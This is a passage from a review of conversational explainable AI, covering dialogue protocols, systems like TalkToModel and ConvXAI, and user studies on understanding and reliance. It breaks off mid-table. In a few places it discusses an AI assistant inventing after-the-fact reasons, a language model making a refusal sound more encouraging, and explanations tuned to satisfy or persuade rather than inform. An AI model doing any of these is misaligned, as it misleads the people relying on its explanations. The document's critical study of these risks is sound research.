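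Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke it because people overlapped their moves, for instance by starting an argument before the agent had answered their last question. A good fit was likely, since the researcher followed the protocol on the agent's side and the protocol permits most ordinary replies. The study also didn't measure whether players understood the predictions any better. Madumal and colleagues left out Walton's examination because they hadn't found one in their transcripts. In their protocol, the explainee only affirms that they have understood, which is much weaker evidence of understanding than passing a test.

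These models mostly assume that the parties know at the start what needs explaining. *Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that the explainer and explainee build the explanation together, and that what needs explaining is a "moving target". The explainer monitors how well the explainee understands and adjusts the help to match, and the explainee gives cues that steer the explainer. Personalising an explanation in advance, from a profile of the user's job and expertise, isn't enough, because the user's understanding changes during the conversation.

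The loan applicant could easily show this pattern. They first ask whether their income was too low. When they hear about two missed payments, they realise that they knew of only one and want to know where the second came from. Even the best possible answer about income would not address that question. The applicant can help decide which cause to discuss, but can't help decide what the causes were unless they have evidence that a record is wrong.

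### The three-stage cycle

Dazeley and colleagues propose a cycle that a system could follow:

1. It interprets the question. This requires a model of what the explainee currently understands, since the same words can express different worries.
2. It looks for false assumptions in the question and corrects them.
3. It answers at the highest relevant level that played a part in the decision and that it hasn't yet explained. The levels run from perception up to what others expect of the system.

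The system then checks whether the explainee has reached quiescence, a state in which they understand and accept the explanation well enough that they don't need to ask more questions. If they haven't, the cycle starts again. The explainee might ask for more detail, look confused or turn to a different topic. A confused look counts as a request for an explanation from a lower level.

### A conversation about the car

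The opening question, the first answer and two follow-up questions come from Dazeley and colleagues' example of a self-driving car. The rest of this conversation is invented.

A passenger asks why the car didn't give way to the pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system first interprets the question. A passenger probably wants to know whether the car is safe, while an insurer would want to know who was at fault. The system then checks two assumptions against the log, that there was such a pedestrian and that the car had detected her, and finds that both are correct. It therefore answers at the highest level, by saying that the car believed it had the right of way and that the pedestrian would expect it to continue.

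The passenger asks whether the pedestrian showed any sign of giving way. The system answers from one level down, the car's beliefs about her intentions. It explains that she slowed down near the kerb and the car predicted that she would stop. When the passenger asks how the car could tell, the system gives a meta-explanation. The car based its prediction on her walking speed and distance from the kerb, and estimated an 80% chance that she would stop.

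Next the passenger asks why the car was in the right lane, which begins a new line of questions. The system replies that the car's exit was approaching. The passenger frowns, because they hadn't noticed an exit, and the system adds that the car had read a sign 400 metres back. The passenger has no more questions, and the conversation ends.

If the log had shown that the car never recognised a person, the second stage would have changed the stages after it. The system would have had to correct the passenger's assumption, go straight to the lowest level of explanation, and report that the car detected something but did not identify it as a person with a bicycle.

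Starting at the highest level can leave a fault hidden even when every answer is true. Suppose the car had recognised the pedestrian only one second before it reached her. A passenger satisfied with the answer about the right of way would never ask what the car saw, and so would not learn that it recognised her late. The Tempe car's unstable classifications were a fault of this kind. As with the lender's omissions, the system should provide a lower-level fact without being asked if it would change what the passenger concludes.

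### When the explainee stops asking

Quiescence is a state of mind, but a system can observe only signs of it, mainly that the person has stopped asking questions. People stop for several reasons. The passenger may have understood the answer about the right of way and found it reasonable, in which case the rule has worked. Or they may have been persuaded only because "right of way" sounds like a legal ruling.

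Someone may also give up on getting an explanation. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a fictional 72-year-old, Margaret, whose health app flags something for her to discuss with her doctor. She asks what she said to prompt this. The app replies with figures: fatigue on five of the last seven days, average blood pressure of 142/91, and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the reply twice, puts her phone down, and doesn't raise the matter at her next appointment. A system that mistook her silence for quiescence would record the conversation as a success.

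The rule fails most badly when a person has been misled. A false explanation that fits everything the passenger already believes leaves them with nothing to ask, so it may end their questions sooner than a true explanation that surprises them.

Dazeley and colleagues recognise that a conversation can end because the explainee is frustrated or rejects the explanation, but they don't give the system a reliable way to tell frustration from satisfaction. They also describe conversational explanation as "utility-driven", with quiescence as the measure of utility. A developer who trained a system to reach quiescence would create the incentive they warn about elsewhere, to satisfy the explainee instead of telling the truth.

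Quiescence is a sensible rule for when to stop talking, because a passenger who has heard enough doesn't want the car to keep explaining itself. It is a poor measure of whether the explanation worked, partly because it penalises good explanations that people understand but object to. An applicant who fully understands the scoring formula but thinks it unfair may keep arguing.

Walton's examination is a better measure. The system could ask the passenger what the car would have done if the pedestrian had kept walking at the same speed. It should check the answer against a simulation of the car rather than its own explanation, since otherwise a passenger could pass by repeating a false explanation. Few passengers would want to be tested after a near miss, so this suits training safety drivers better than everyday use.

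### When the conversation must end in understanding

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, prove that, under certain conditions, a conversation will end with the explainee understanding. They represent an explanation as a tree with starting claims at the top. Each step below derives a new claim from earlier ones, down to the claim that needs explaining. The explainee understands the explanation if they can justify every starting claim and every step.

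After each explanation, the explainee reports which parts they can justify. The explainer rules out explanations that depend on parts the explainee can't justify, then picks the remaining explanation with the fewest doubtful parts, breaking ties by the fewest steps. The new explanation may be a fuller account of a part the explainee couldn't justify or a fresh answer to the original question.

In the paper's example, a chatbot tells a user to drink more water. It explains that being sick leads to fluid loss and that drinking replaces the fluid. The user says they know they are sick but don't see why this would lead to fluid loss. Because explaining that step would take too long, the chatbot instead says that being sick can make the user thirsty, so they should drink more. The user can justify both steps, and the conversation ends.

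The proof depends on the explainer knowing at least one explanation that the explainee can follow. Honest feedback never rules that explanation out, because the explainee never reports a problem with a part they can justify. There are only finitely many explanations to try, so the explainer eventually reaches one that works.

Each of these conditions can fail in practice. Margaret might tell the app she understands just to end the conversation, so her feedback wouldn't be honest. A finite list of explanations can still be too long for anyone to sit through. For a large neural network, there may be no explanation of its mechanism that a lay person could follow, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

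The logic also assumes that everything either party believes is true, so the explainee can't be misled and has no way to correct the explainer. If an applicant can't justify the claim that they missed two payments, the lender in this model explains the claim further or gives a different explanation. But a real applicant may be unable to justify the claim because it is wrong. The protocol of Madumal and colleagues at least allows for an argument at this point.

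Luo and colleagues leave acceptance for future work. They give the example of a driver who tells a police officer that they were speeding to get to a party. The officer understands the explanation but doesn't accept it.

### Turning a question into an operation

None of these models specifies where the content of an answer comes from. In one common design, a language model works out what the user is asking, and ordinary code produces the answer.

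Suppose the loan applicant asks whether it would help to pay off some debt and bring their debt-to-income ratio down to 25%. The language model translates this into an instruction to take this application, set the ratio to 25% and predict the outcome. Code runs the scoring formula, which gives 2.5. A template then turns the result into a sentence, such as "With a debt-to-income ratio of 25%, we would still refuse the loan." If the applicant asks which factor mattered most, the language model translates the question into a request for a feature attribution. If they ask what would have been enough to get the loan, it requests a counterfactual.

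The language model doesn't need information about why the lender refuses people. If it mistranslates the question, the applicant gets the answer to a different question, but that answer still comes from the lender's formula.

### TalkToModel

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) presented an early system of this kind in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. TalkToModel works with models that make predictions from tables of data, such as one that predicts diabetes from age, weight and blood tests. Its instruction language has operations for selecting a group of people, changing their data, predicting outcomes, ranking features, finding counterfactuals and describing the model's typical mistakes. Users can combine these operations in one question.

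In one sample conversation, a user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30 and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The system selects the patients and predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them. It then raises their BMI, runs the model again and gets 69.9%. When the user asks which features matter more than BMI "for these people", the system uses an operation that the loan chatbot lacked to retrieve the earlier selection, so the answer still covers patients over 30.

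TalkToModel also has to choose an attribution method, and different methods often disagree. It runs several, slightly alters the features each ranks highest, and measures how much the prediction changes. It normally keeps the method whose top features have the largest effect. This is a basic test of faithfulness, and the user doesn't need to know about it.

Slack and colleagues taught a language model to translate questions into instructions by training it on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs for each dataset, which they generated from templates. They then tested it on questions that other people had reworded. Their best version, based on T5, produced exactly the right instruction for 64% of questions about credit, 66% about reoffending and 77% about diabetes. When a question combined operations in a way that the training examples hadn't covered, accuracy was between 24% and 51%. T5 is tiny by current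 standards, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

Slack and colleagues restricted the language model to instructions that the program could run. This avoids error messages, but if the language model turns a question into the wrong instruction, the user gets a fluent and correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel's replies restate the group and the change they refer to, so an attentive user may notice the mistake.

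In the user study, 45 health care workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered questions about a diabetes model. They used TalkToModel for half of the questions and a standard dashboard of charts for the other half. The health care workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel, and 91.8% of those answers were right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. So they got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across the study, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

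These are large differences, but the questions mostly asked people to look something up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. Nearly half of the health care workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required several steps to find the right chart. The study therefore shows that asking is easier than searching, but not that people came away with a better idea of how the model works. The machine learning group got every question they answered with TalkToModel right, yet only 54% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One participant almost always preferred to look at the data and draw their own conclusion.

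### ConvXAI

*ConvXAI* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar design to helping researchers improve the abstracts of their papers. (Garofalo and colleagues describe a different system with the same name.) One model labels each sentence by its function, such as background or purpose, and another scores how well its style matches that of papers at a chosen conference. A chatbot explains the labels and scores.

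A classifier assigns each question to one of ten types of explanation or to "other". The system then runs the matching method and puts the result into a template. It also keeps track of the conversation. Suppose it has suggested that a sentence labelled "purpose" should give background instead. If the user then asks how to change the label, the system treats "background" as the intended label and offers a rewritten sentence. It takes this foil from the conversation, so it doesn't have to ask the user for it.

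The language model GPT-3 rewrites the sentence, so this operation is less reliable than running a formula. The only way to know whether the first model would label the new sentence "background" is to run it through that model.

An early trial with seven users showed that a long list of available explanations overwhelmed people, so ConvXAI starts with a summary and suggests a few next questions. Shen and colleagues compared it with a version that offered the same types of explanation behind buttons. Thirteen people rated how well each system helped them understand the feedback, and ConvXAI averaged 4.07 out of 5 against 3.69 for the buttons. They rated its explanations as more sufficient, 4.23 against 3.31. They also rated ConvXAI higher for improving their writing, but only three of the thirteen revised an abstract during the session.

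Eight of them returned for a second study and rewrote abstracts with both systems. They resubmitted their drafts about twice as often with ConvXAI, and its own models gave the revised abstracts higher scores than the originals. But a professional editor saw no improvement in the writing. The originals averaged 6.5 out of 10, as did the abstracts revised with buttons, while those revised with ConvXAI averaged 6.38.

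The editor's ratings barely correlated with the models' scores. The conversation seems to have helped people get higher scores from the models, but those scores were a poor measure of writing quality. Explaining a bad judgement well can make people better at meeting the wrong standard. One editor and eight writers are too few to settle whether the tool helps, but any system that explains how to get a better score carries this risk.

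### Letting the language model write the explanation

A developer can skip the operations and ask a language model to explain the decision. This is easier to build and gives more natural conversations. If the applicant asks whether it would help to reduce their ratio to 25%, the model might reply that paying off debt would strengthen the application. Doing so would improve the score, but the lender would still refuse. The model didn't run the formula to produce its reply, so an applicant who relied on that reply might pay off the debt, apply again and be refused.

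Mathur and Desai describe a subtler case. David tells a travel assistant that he is on a budget, likes the outdoors and is bringing a child. It recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it says it prioritized family-friendly parks because of what he had told it. This sounds like a good conversational explanation because it uses what David said earlier. But the assistant may have come up with this reason after making the recommendation, and David has no way to tell. A developer could check by rerunning the request without mentioning the child and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

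Slack and colleagues used templates to keep the system from inventing information. For future work, they suggested having a language model write the replies from the results of the operations. This would improve the prose but bring back some of the risk of invented information, because the model could turn "still refused at 25%" into something more encouraging. Before the user sees each reply, a program could check its figures and outcome against the actual results. Garofalo and colleagues would also have the system report a measure of each explanation's reliability. For an attribution, this might be how much the prediction changes when the top features change.

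### Timing, tone and repair

Mathur and Desai argue that researchers have treated conversation as a way to deliver explanations that already exist. In their view, timing, tone and the repair of misunderstandings are part of the explanation. On this view, researchers should study the whole sequence of turns that produced and refined the explanation, not just a single output from the system. They call their paper a provocation and support it with three scenarios but no experiment.

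Kimi is preparing for an exam with an AI tutor and gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, the tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. The explanation is correct, but she keeps misreading which term to isolate. A human tutor would notice the pattern and ask her what she thinks went wrong.

The scenario makes a strong case for including repair, because repair changes what the tutor explains. Kimi needs different information, and the tutor can learn which only from her mistakes. No single explanation could have been right for every student who makes an error on that problem.

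Timing can matter in a similar way. Margaret's app could have started with her tiredness, asked whether she had noticed it herself, and left the blood pressure for the next turn. She would have received the same facts, but with a chance to say she was confused before the app added more.

Tone is harder to classify, because a warmer voice might have encouraged Margaret to talk to her doctor but could equally make David more confident in a reason the assistant made up. Mathur and Desai warn that fluent explanations tailored to the conversation may encourage too much trust. A developer could test for this by giving people the same facts in two different tones and asking them to predict what the system will do in new cases. If the warmer version makes people more willing to act on the system's advice but no better at predicting when it will be wrong, the tone is persuading them without helping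 them understand the system.

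## Whether conversation improves understanding

Researchers can test whether people understand a system by asking them to predict what it will do, say what change would alter a decision, or identify where it goes wrong. Here is a question of each kind about the invented lender, which approves any application that scores 3 or more.

| What the person can do | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
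| Predict the output in a new case | An applicant earns 60,000, has a debt-to-income ratio of 40% and missed three payments. What will the lender decide? | It will approve the loan, because 12 − 4 − 4.5 = 3.5. |
| Say what change would alter the output | How high could that applicant's ratio go before the lender refused? | 45%, where the score is exactly 3. |
| Spot an error | An applicant earns 50,000, has a ratio of 30% and has three missed payments on record, all of them the bank's mistakes. Is the decision sound? | No. The lender refuses at 2.5, but the score would be 7 with a correct record. |

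"How well do you understand how the lender decides, from 1 to 7?" measures self-rated understanding and has no right answer. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work (the illusion of explanatory depth), so a high rating can't replace a good score on the other questions.

A person may have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who has noticed that high earners usually get loans would probably predict the decision correctly, but might not know how much debt would lead to a refusal. Guessing can also look like understanding. If the lender approves 80% of applicants, a person who always answers "approve" will be right 80% of the time. Careful studies therefore test people both before and after the explanation, or use equal numbers of approvals and refusals.

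What a test measures also depends on whether people can consult the system while taking it. Participants in the TalkToModel study had the system open during the test, so their good results show that they could find information quickly, but they might have remembered little of it an hour later.

### What researchers knew before

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported in a 2021 retrospective on DARPA's explainable AI programme that participants in its user studies liked getting explanations but didn't always perform better with them. Explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, and the mental effort of interpreting them could reduce performance. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong. These results predate chatbots built on large language models and concern explanations in general, but they give reason to doubt that more explanation is always better, and a conversation usually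 provides more of it.

By early 2023, researchers had seldom tested whether the conversation itself helps. Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) searched three databases in February 2023 for their systematic review, *Beyond one-shot explanations*, and selected 15 studies of dialogue-based XAI from 1,339 records. Most of the evaluations collected opinions or explored what people asked. Only Sklar and Azhar measured performance objectively. They tested whether people made better decisions in a treasure hunt when their robot partner could answer why-questions, and found no significant improvement. Fewer than a third of the participants felt the need to ask. So none of the 15 studies objectively tested whether people understand a system better through conversation than from the same explanations without it.

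*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 user studies of interactive explanations of all kinds and describes the evidence for their benefits as unclear.

### Fifteen minutes with an expert

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested conversation under favourable conditions. Their 120 participants were students and staff from many disciplines at a university in Singapore. Each participant saw five photographs that three image classifiers had labelled identically, along with pictures showing which parts of each photograph mattered most to each classifier. LIME produced these pictures for half of the participants and Grad-CAM for the other half. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new photographs. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, the best choice was the classifier that used both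 the head and the body and ignored the background.

Half of the participants then discussed an explanation in a chat window for 15 minutes on average. They thought they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The others spent 15 minutes reading the explanation alone. Everyone then retook the test.

| Group | Right choices before | Right choices after | Self-rated understanding before (1–7) | Self-rated understanding after |
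|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

With either method, people who had a conversation gained about 12 percentage points more than people who read, or a little over half a question out of five. Their ratings of their own understanding also rose, by almost the same amount in both conversation groups. After talking to the expert, the LIME group rated their understanding nearly as high as the Grad-CAM group did, but the LIME group still chose the wrong classifier almost half the time.

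The transcripts suggest why talking helped. Grad-CAM's pictures are heat maps, and several participants thought that the classifier measured heat. One asked how it could do so from a picture, since the animal in a picture isn't warm. Others thought that the explanation method was the classifier. Zhang and colleagues often couldn't anticipate what people would ask. A person who thinks the classifier measures heat can reread the page for 15 minutes and still think so, because the page doesn't mention that mistake.

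The experiment controlled for time but not for information. About two-thirds of the 397 questions were about the basics of machine learning, what explanation methods are, or how they work, so the conversation groups got background teaching that the readers didn't. A written introduction with a sentence such as "the colours show importance, not temperature" might have produced much of the same gain. The questions were also answered by a human expert, and an automated system could have explained things less well. Finally, the researchers picked photographs for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, so the result applies when the explanations are informative.

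### Giving both groups the same information

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of conversation. They recruited 200 people online to learn about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group got a written report with all the explanations. The other could click on questions, such as which attributes mattered most, to get the same explanations one at a time in a chat window.

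Before seeing any explanations, the groups were about equally good at the task. Afterwards, the group that had asked questions was significantly better at predicting the model's output (p = 0.004). The gain was moderate, since the published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from this group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were.

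There are reasons for caution about these results. The researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers by "work life balance", an attribute with random values added to catch inattentive participants. But a confusing explanation could also lead someone to make that mistake, so excluding these people may have skewed the comparison. The researchers also don't report separate times for the two groups, and the group that asked questions did no better on the tests during the learning phase. Finally, the conversation was very limited, because participants chose questions from a menu and couldn't ask their own.

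Within the question group, the people who improved most asked more questions. They typically began with the most important attributes and then looked at what would happen if one attribute changed. This may be a good way to learn, or keener people may both ask more and learn more. Even the people who improved most rated the answers about changing one attribute least useful, although they had used them more than the people who didn't improve did.

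### A chatbot against a good list of answers

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from an experiment with a chatbot built on an OpenAI language model. The 42 participants all worked in decision-making roles. They predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. This model made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind.

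All participants saw the model's predictions and a plot of how each factor contributed to them. One group could ask the chatbot about the predictions and the plot during practice on 16 cases, while the other could consult a written list of questions and answers. Neither group had this help in the final test.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
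| Right answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Right answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

Both groups did better than the model, but the differences between the two groups were small and not statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues say they wouldn't expect this to change substantially even with a much larger sample, but 42 people are too few to support that conclusion. For the questions about how the model works, the results are compatible with the chatbot being anywhere from roughly 10 percentage points worse to 15 points better. The study could easily have failed to detect a benefit as large as the one in Zhang's experiment.

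Still, the written list is a much better alternative to the chatbot than rereading an explanation. The researchers based it partly on common questions from earlier tests, so it already covered some of what people wanted to know. Participants also made only modest use of the help, and the model was transparent, so its plots may have been enough. The planned full study will include a group with no assistance and a model that people can't inspect. Until then, it is unclear whether the chatbot and the list helped equally or didn't help at all.

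### Finding the right answer for one patient

A dashboard is harder to use than a list because people have to work out which chart answers their question. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compares a dashboard with a conversational assistant for a model that predicts heart disease. Both systems used the same model and explanation methods. Ten people took part, but the researchers excluded five whose responses showed signs of cheating, such as AI-generated answers. The other five, who worked or studied in health care, used both systems. With so few participants, the results can suggest problems to look for but can't establish how common they are.

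All five participants correctly reported a patient's prediction with either system and could say what would happen if one value changed. Their answers differed when the researchers asked which factor had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. Four of the five gave the right factor with the assistant, but with the dashboard all five gave the factor that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, and two participants said they weren't sure which one the question referred to.

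The lender would make the same mistake if it told a refused applicant that income matters most to the model in general, when the missed payments had counted most against this applicant. The assistant avoided the mistake by answering about the patient under discussion. A dashboard could do the same with a heading such as "for this patient only", so the advantage may come more from clearer labels than from conversation.

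The assistant also introduced a confusion that the dashboard didn't. When the researchers asked participants to describe the predictive model, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that interpreted the questions. A simple decision tree made the predictions. Anyone who confuses the two will find it hard to judge when the predictions might be wrong.

Participants rated their own understanding much higher with the assistant, typically by two points on a five-point scale. Their test results don't support a difference that large, since they were equally good with both systems on two of the main questions. The most experienced clinician rated the systems the same. All three participants interviewed wanted a tool that combined the two.

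### Reading too much into an explanation

People can fully understand an explanation and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In the feature attributions for the refused loan, income counted for −2 and missed payments for −2.25, compared with the average applicant. Someone might conclude that the applicant should increase any input with a negative number. That works for income, but for missed payments it would mean missing more of them. Common sense prevents the mistake here, but it may not with an unfamiliar input such as the number of credit accounts.

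In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Four of them read attributions this way. Seven treated the inputs in a counterfactual as the most important ones, although a counterfactual gives only a change that would be enough to alter the outcome. Hardly anyone said that an explanation couldn't answer the question.

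The researchers call such explanations leaky, because reading them correctly depends on details they leave out. Showing people several explanations on a dashboard didn't reliably help. One participant had wrongly ranked the inputs by looking at curves of how the score would change. When the attributions seemed to agree, the participant took this as proof that the curves were the right way to rank them. An ordinary conversational system didn't reliably help either, because it answered the new question with a suitable explanation but never told people that they had misread the earlier one.

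Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot, also called Explanation Navigator, that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. An applicant who asks whether "debts: −0.5" means that paying off debt is pointless would learn that an attribution doesn't show the effect of a change, and then see that a ratio of 20% would be enough for approval.

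The researchers tested this with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Some saw attributions and others saw curves showing how the score changes with each input. For each type of explanation, one group got the explanation with a short note, another could talk to a chatbot that only explained the limits, and the last used the full Navigator. Participants could not use the chatbots during the test. Four of the ten test questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

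| Right answers | Explanation and note | Chatbot that explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These gains are large, and a habit of answering "cannot tell" does not explain them. People could have picked up that habit because most of their questions to the chatbots went beyond the explanation on the screen. But it would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, and those scores rose with the full Navigator for both types of explanation. People did not notice the improvement much, as their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between the groups.

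The comparison doesn't show how much the conversation contributed. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without one, and had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. They also received information that the other group didn't. People spent about the same time with either chatbot, so the full Navigator's further gain probably came from its extra explanations. A printed warning next to each chart, with a second chart that answers the most common question, might work nearly as well, but the experiment tested neither this nor an ordinary chatbot.

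The test also measured whether people understood the explanation, which isn't quite the same as understanding the model. A person who correctly answers "cannot tell" has avoided a false belief, but may still not know what the model would do.

### Where the gains were real and where people only felt them

The best evidence of an improvement is in how well people predict a model's output. In the experiment with identical explanations, people who chose their own questions predicted the income model's output better, but didn't feel they understood the model better. The participants were lay people, and the model used familiar attributes such as age and occupation. An earlier trial with 80 computer science students used medical data, and the students struggled with the feature names.

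There is less evidence on whether conversation helps people understand what change would alter an output. In the health care study, all five participants gave a substantive answer to such a question with the assistant. With the dashboard, four did and one gave up on the chart, a difference too small to mean much. Explanation Navigator helped people read curves that answer this kind of question, but they also had more time and information.

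The bicycle experiment found that a chatbot gave participants no significant advantage in spotting errors. Zhang's participants got better at choosing the most reliable classifier, a related skill, but they had a human expert to help them.

The health care ratings and the ConvXAI writing assistant are the clearest cases of a gain mainly in how well people felt they understood. ConvXAI's users rated their understanding higher, but Shen and colleagues found that an editor saw no improvement in the users' abstracts. In Zhang's experiment, self-rated and measured understanding both improved, though people's ratings poorly predicted how well they did. None of these studies shows that conversation helps specialists who already know a model well.

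Novelty could also have affected some of the results. In 2023, a system that seemed to answer any question may have held people's attention better than a page of text did. By 2026, familiarity with such systems may sometimes have the opposite effect. Two of the people interviewed in the health care study compared the assistant with ChatGPT and Claude, and wanted the record of earlier questions that those products keep.

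### An experiment that would isolate conversation

A better experiment would keep the information and the time the same and change only who decides what to ask. The lender could assign applicants at random to three groups:

- Applicants in the conversation group ask a chatbot whatever they like about the refusal.
- Each applicant in the transcript group reads the record of one of those conversations, for as long as it lasted.
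- Applicants in the document group get the same facts for the same length of time, arranged by topic.

Applicants in the transcript group would see the same words as those in the conversation group, but someone else would have asked the questions. If conversation helps because it deals with a person's own misunderstandings, the conversation group should do better than the transcript group. If these two groups did equally well and better than the document group, the order or style of a dialogue would be the more likely cause. If all three groups did equally well, the lender could publish a good document instead of running a chatbot.

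All the applicants should start by explaining the same loan decision, so that the researchers know what each person already believed. They should also practise with the chatbot on another topic first, to reduce the effect of novelty. Software should write the replies, because the question is what people would learn from a system that a lender could use. A separate group could talk to a human expert instead, to show how much the software might improve.

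The researchers should test participants once they no longer have access to the chatbot or the documents, and again a week later. The test should include new applicants whose outcomes participants must predict, changes to work out, errors to find and some questions that the explanations can't answer. The researchers should mark the answers against the lender's formula. They should also ask for self-ratings, but report them separately.

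Such an experiment needs more people than most of these studies had. A common rule of thumb for a good chance (80%) of detecting a real difference between two groups is:

People per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In the bicycle experiment, people's scores on questions about how the model works varied with a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 12-point gain, like the one in Zhang's experiment, would take about 44 people per group, and detecting a 6-point gain would take about 178. The bicycle experiment had about 21 people per group.

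## Whether conversation leads people to rely on AI when they should

A loan officer can know exactly how a credit model works and still accept its answer when it is wrong. A test of understanding wouldn't detect this, because it measures what people know about a system, not what they do with its advice.

Trust in the model is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is acting on the model's advice. An officer may follow a model they distrust because disagreeing means extra paperwork, or trust it and still overrule it because they know something about the applicant. Reliance is appropriate when the officer follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from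 incorrect advice and then act on the difference.

### Counting good and bad changes of mind

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, but it can mislead. If the officer and the model both refuse an application, the officer may never have looked at the model's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the two agreed from the start. Many experimenters therefore ask for the person's own answer, show the AI's, and then ask again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that a record of the first answers lets researchers work out how well an ideal user could have done by combining them with the AI's.

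Two measures use only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person held firm.

Suppose an officer and an AI each answer yes or no to whether each of 100 applicants will repay. They are both right about 50 and both wrong about 10. Only the AI is right about 30, and only the officer is right about the other 10. Alone, the officer would get 60 right and the AI 80. Assume the officer never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

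If the officer switches in 12 of the 30 cases and keeps the original answer in 6 of the 10, the officer makes 50 + 12 + 6 = 68 correct decisions. The officer agrees with the AI in 50 + 10 + 12 + 4 = 76 cases, including 4 in which the officer gave up a right answer. Suppose the AI then adds a persuasive explanation, and the officer switches in 18 of the 30 cases but keeps the original answer in only 1 of the 10.

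| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions | Agreements with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 12 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 68 | 76 |
| With the persuasive explanation | 18 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 69 | 87 |
| Always following the AI | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Switching only when the AI is right | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 90 | 90 |

With the explanation, the officer agrees with the AI eleven more times but makes only one more correct decision, and catches one of the AI's mistakes instead of six. A company would miss this drop in caught mistakes if it tracked only agreement, which would make the explanation look like a great success, or only accuracy, which would show almost no effect.

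The officer could not tell good advice from bad even before the explanation. They switched 40% of the time whether the AI was right (12 of 30) or wrong (4 of 10). With the explanation, they switched 60% of the time when the AI was right and 90% when it was wrong, which is worse than switching at random.

Always following the AI gives 80 correct decisions, more than the officer gets in either case. Someone who can't tell when the AI is wrong would therefore do better on average by copying it, although their self-reliance would be zero. But a bank that pays an officer to review the AI's decisions presumably wants those ten mistakes caught, especially if some of them are costly, so self-reliance matters more for that purpose than the total number of correct decisions.

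### A loan task with five kinds of help

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how conversation affects these measures. Its 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning, each judged ten loan applications that listed eleven facts, such as income, loan amount and credit history. The researchers chose applications so that the AI judged seven of the ten correctly, because 20 people in a pilot had got about 60% right without it. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They earned £4, plus 5p for each correct decision.

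All five groups saw the AI's answer, and the help they got in judging it differed:

- One group got no explanation.
- Another got a dashboard with five types of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a "what if" tool.
- A third could get the same explanations from a chatbot by pressing buttons.
- A fourth used that chatbot with an addition based on Miller's evaluative AI. It steered people towards the three facts they had called most important when they decided alone.
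- The last group could type any question to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and described the results in its own words.

| Group | Agreement with the AI | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
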